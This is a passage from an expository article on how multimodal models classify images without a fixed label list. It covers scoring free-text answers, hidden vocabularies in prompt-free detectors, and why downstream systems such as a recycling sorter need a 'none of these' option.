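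Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open models in this test are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do much better. The test also uses questions about events in a video rather than a list of class names. The results are good evidence that high accuracy when the right answer is present does not guarantee rejection when it is absent. They are weaker evidence about how often a current model would call a wolf a dog.

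### Naming things without a list

Removing the list makes answers harder to score, since "sofa" is a right answer for a picture labelled "couch". Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, asked 13 models "What type of object is in this image?" for ten image collections, and scored the answers in four ways:

- **Text inclusion** checks whether the answer contains the label word for word.
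- **Llama inclusion** asks a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, whether the answer fits the label.
- **Semantic similarity** is the cosine similarity between the text embeddings of the answer and the label.
- **Concept similarity** splits the answer into parts and takes the highest similarity of any part to the label, so that extra words do no harm.

The measures can give opposite results for the same model. On photos of cars and aircraft with labels as exact as the model and year, LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 0% by text inclusion and had the lowest concept similarity of the 13 models, but its score of 76.7% by Llama inclusion was the highest. It most likely gave answers such as "car", which the Llama judge accepted as true but the other measures scored low because they were far too broad.

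Conti and colleagues use this disagreement to sort the answers. For a picture labelled "pug", the answer "pug" is correct and specific, while "dog" is correct but generic. "Pomeranian" is wrong but specific, and "sofa" is simply wrong. Telling the models to be specific made their answers worse overall. Naming the subject, as in "What type of flower is in this image?", worked better and turned an average of 12.5% of the generic answers into specific ones. The word "flower" indicates how specific a name the user wants, which is some of the information a list would have given.

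Example pictures might convey the same thing. Garosi, Farina and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers* that models perform poorly when the information given with such examples is imperfect. Their method, CIRCLE, gives the examples provisional labels and repeatedly revises each label using the others.

Some of the wrong answers name something else in the picture, such as "bed" for a photo labelled "bedroom". Conti and colleagues ran a tagging program over the images and found that 30% to 60% of the wrong answers they examined, depending on the model, closely matched another tag for the same image. The tagger makes mistakes, so the true share could be lower, but single labels clearly understate how often these models are right.

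### Whether any input is still unknown

In older research, an "open-world" system has a set of known classes, must notice when an input belongs to none of them, and then learns the new class. Conti and colleagues point out that they use the term only to mean that nothing restricts the model's answer. Their task has no unknown class to detect.

The definition used so far makes an input unknown relative to a vocabulary, so it cannot be applied when there is no vocabulary. If the vocabulary were taken to be every class name in the language, then strictly no picture of a thing would be unknown. Even a beetle of an undiscovered species would be known, because "beetle" applies to it, and so would a machine part invented yesterday, because it is at least an "object".

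A model may still be unable to name what an image shows. For six of the almost 1,200 labels in the study, none of the 13 models gave an answer that the Llama judge accepted. These labels include watercress and two breeds of cat, the Birman and the Egyptian Mau. In the terms used earlier, the Egyptian Mau is unfamiliar to these models rather than unknown.

Free text lets a model distinguish an unlisted class from an unfamiliar one in its answer, which a single CLIP score can't do. If the list doesn't include wolves, "none of these" can be right for an image of a wolf even if the model can't identify the animal. If a list of cat breeds includes the Egyptian Mau but the model doesn't recognize one, "I can't tell which of these it is" would be accurate, while "none of these" would be false.

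### Lists that the user cannot see

Some systems that don't ask the user for a list of labels have one built in. Researchers call an object detector "prompt-free" if it names objects without class names from the user. *Identifying the Unknown* (Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter, 2026) describes one such detector, YOLOE, which finds regions that seem to contain objects, then matches each against a fixed vocabulary of 4,585 tags. The tags come from an earlier image-tagging model, whose developers extracted tags from 14 million captions and added about a thousand by hand from existing classification datasets.

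An object whose name isn't among the tags is unknown relative to that hidden list. If the tags include "bowl" but not "mortar", the detector may label a mortar "bowl", just as a CLIP classifier would with the same names. Someone who typed "bowl" and "cup" would know that "bowl" might only mean "closer to a bowl than to a cup", but the user of a prompt-free detector never saw the alternatives and has no obvious way to add "mortar" to them. A very broad tag such as "object" covers the mortar, but it would reduce the problem only if the detector chose it over "bowl".

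*Auto-Vocabulary 3D Object Detection* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds its own vocabulary for finding objects in 3D scans. The system collects the classes from its labelled training data, nouns from automatically written captions of the training images, and labels that another model assigned to objects in those images. It also adds random points near the existing text embeddings to cover ideas that no single word expresses. Each object gets the best-matching entry. The user supplies no vocabulary, but the entries were fixed during training and the matching rule has no "none of these" option, so an object that fits no entry still gets one.

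A model that answers in free text may still be scored against a fixed list of classes. To compute average precision, Zhang and colleagues assign each predicted name to the closest of the benchmark's classes. This gives fair credit for "sofa" when the label is "couch", but it also assigns a class to names that fit none of them.

A longer vocabulary reduces such errors without removing their cause. NOVIC, an image classifier that Allgeuer and colleagues use, writes out its labels freely and covers about 43,000 object nouns. It can only name a whole image, so they combined it with a separate method for finding objects on a robot's table:

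1. They trained a network to reconstruct photos of the empty table.
2. When something is on the table, the network's reconstruction leaves it out, and the difference from the real photo shows where it is.
3. NOVIC names a crop of the photo around each such place.

The system finds objects without using their names, so a mortar is as easy to find as a cup if both stand out equally from the table. Both are "anomalies" in the system's terminology, which means only that they are absent from the photos of the empty table, so a cup is an anomaly even when "cup" is on the user's list.

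The system's average precision was 47.1 when NOVIC answered freely and 59.0 when it chose from a supplied list of candidate class names. A list therefore helps even a system designed to work without one, because it narrows the choice from tens of thousands of nouns to the names that matter for the task.

### When another program needs the answer

A model that can describe anything mostly has no need for an unknown class when a person reads its answers. A visitor who photographs an animal at the zoo wants to know what it is, and "none of these" would be a strange answer.

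The conclusion fails when the answer goes to a system that accepts only certain names. Suppose a recycling plant has chutes for glass, paper and metal, and a ceramic mug comes down the belt. The model correctly writes "ceramic mug", but the machine still has to send the mug somewhere. If it picks the closest listed name, as the ImageNet study did with off-list answers, the mug may go down the glass chute and spoil a batch. The plant needs a fourth chute for everything else and a rule for when to use it. Together these are an unknown class, even if the model has none. The plant would need the fourth chute even with a perfect model, because the mug belongs in none of the other three.

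If the rule compares only the model's words with the three names, the errors that Conti and colleagues describe become sorting errors. "Container" describes both the mug and a tin can, so it doesn't determine which chute to use. If a tin can lies on a sheet of newspaper and the model names the newspaper, the can goes down the paper chute. On a belt with only a paper chute, the model could instead name the can, and the machine would reject the newspaper.

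It is safer to give the model the picture and the three names together and let it answer "none of these". This is the second of the three instructions, and the tests with missing answers measure how often models get it wrong. The plant can still ask the model to describe whatever it rejects. If the log then had hundreds of entries for "ceramic mug", the operator would know which chute to add. A low CLIP score would show only that the mug fitted none of the existing chutes.
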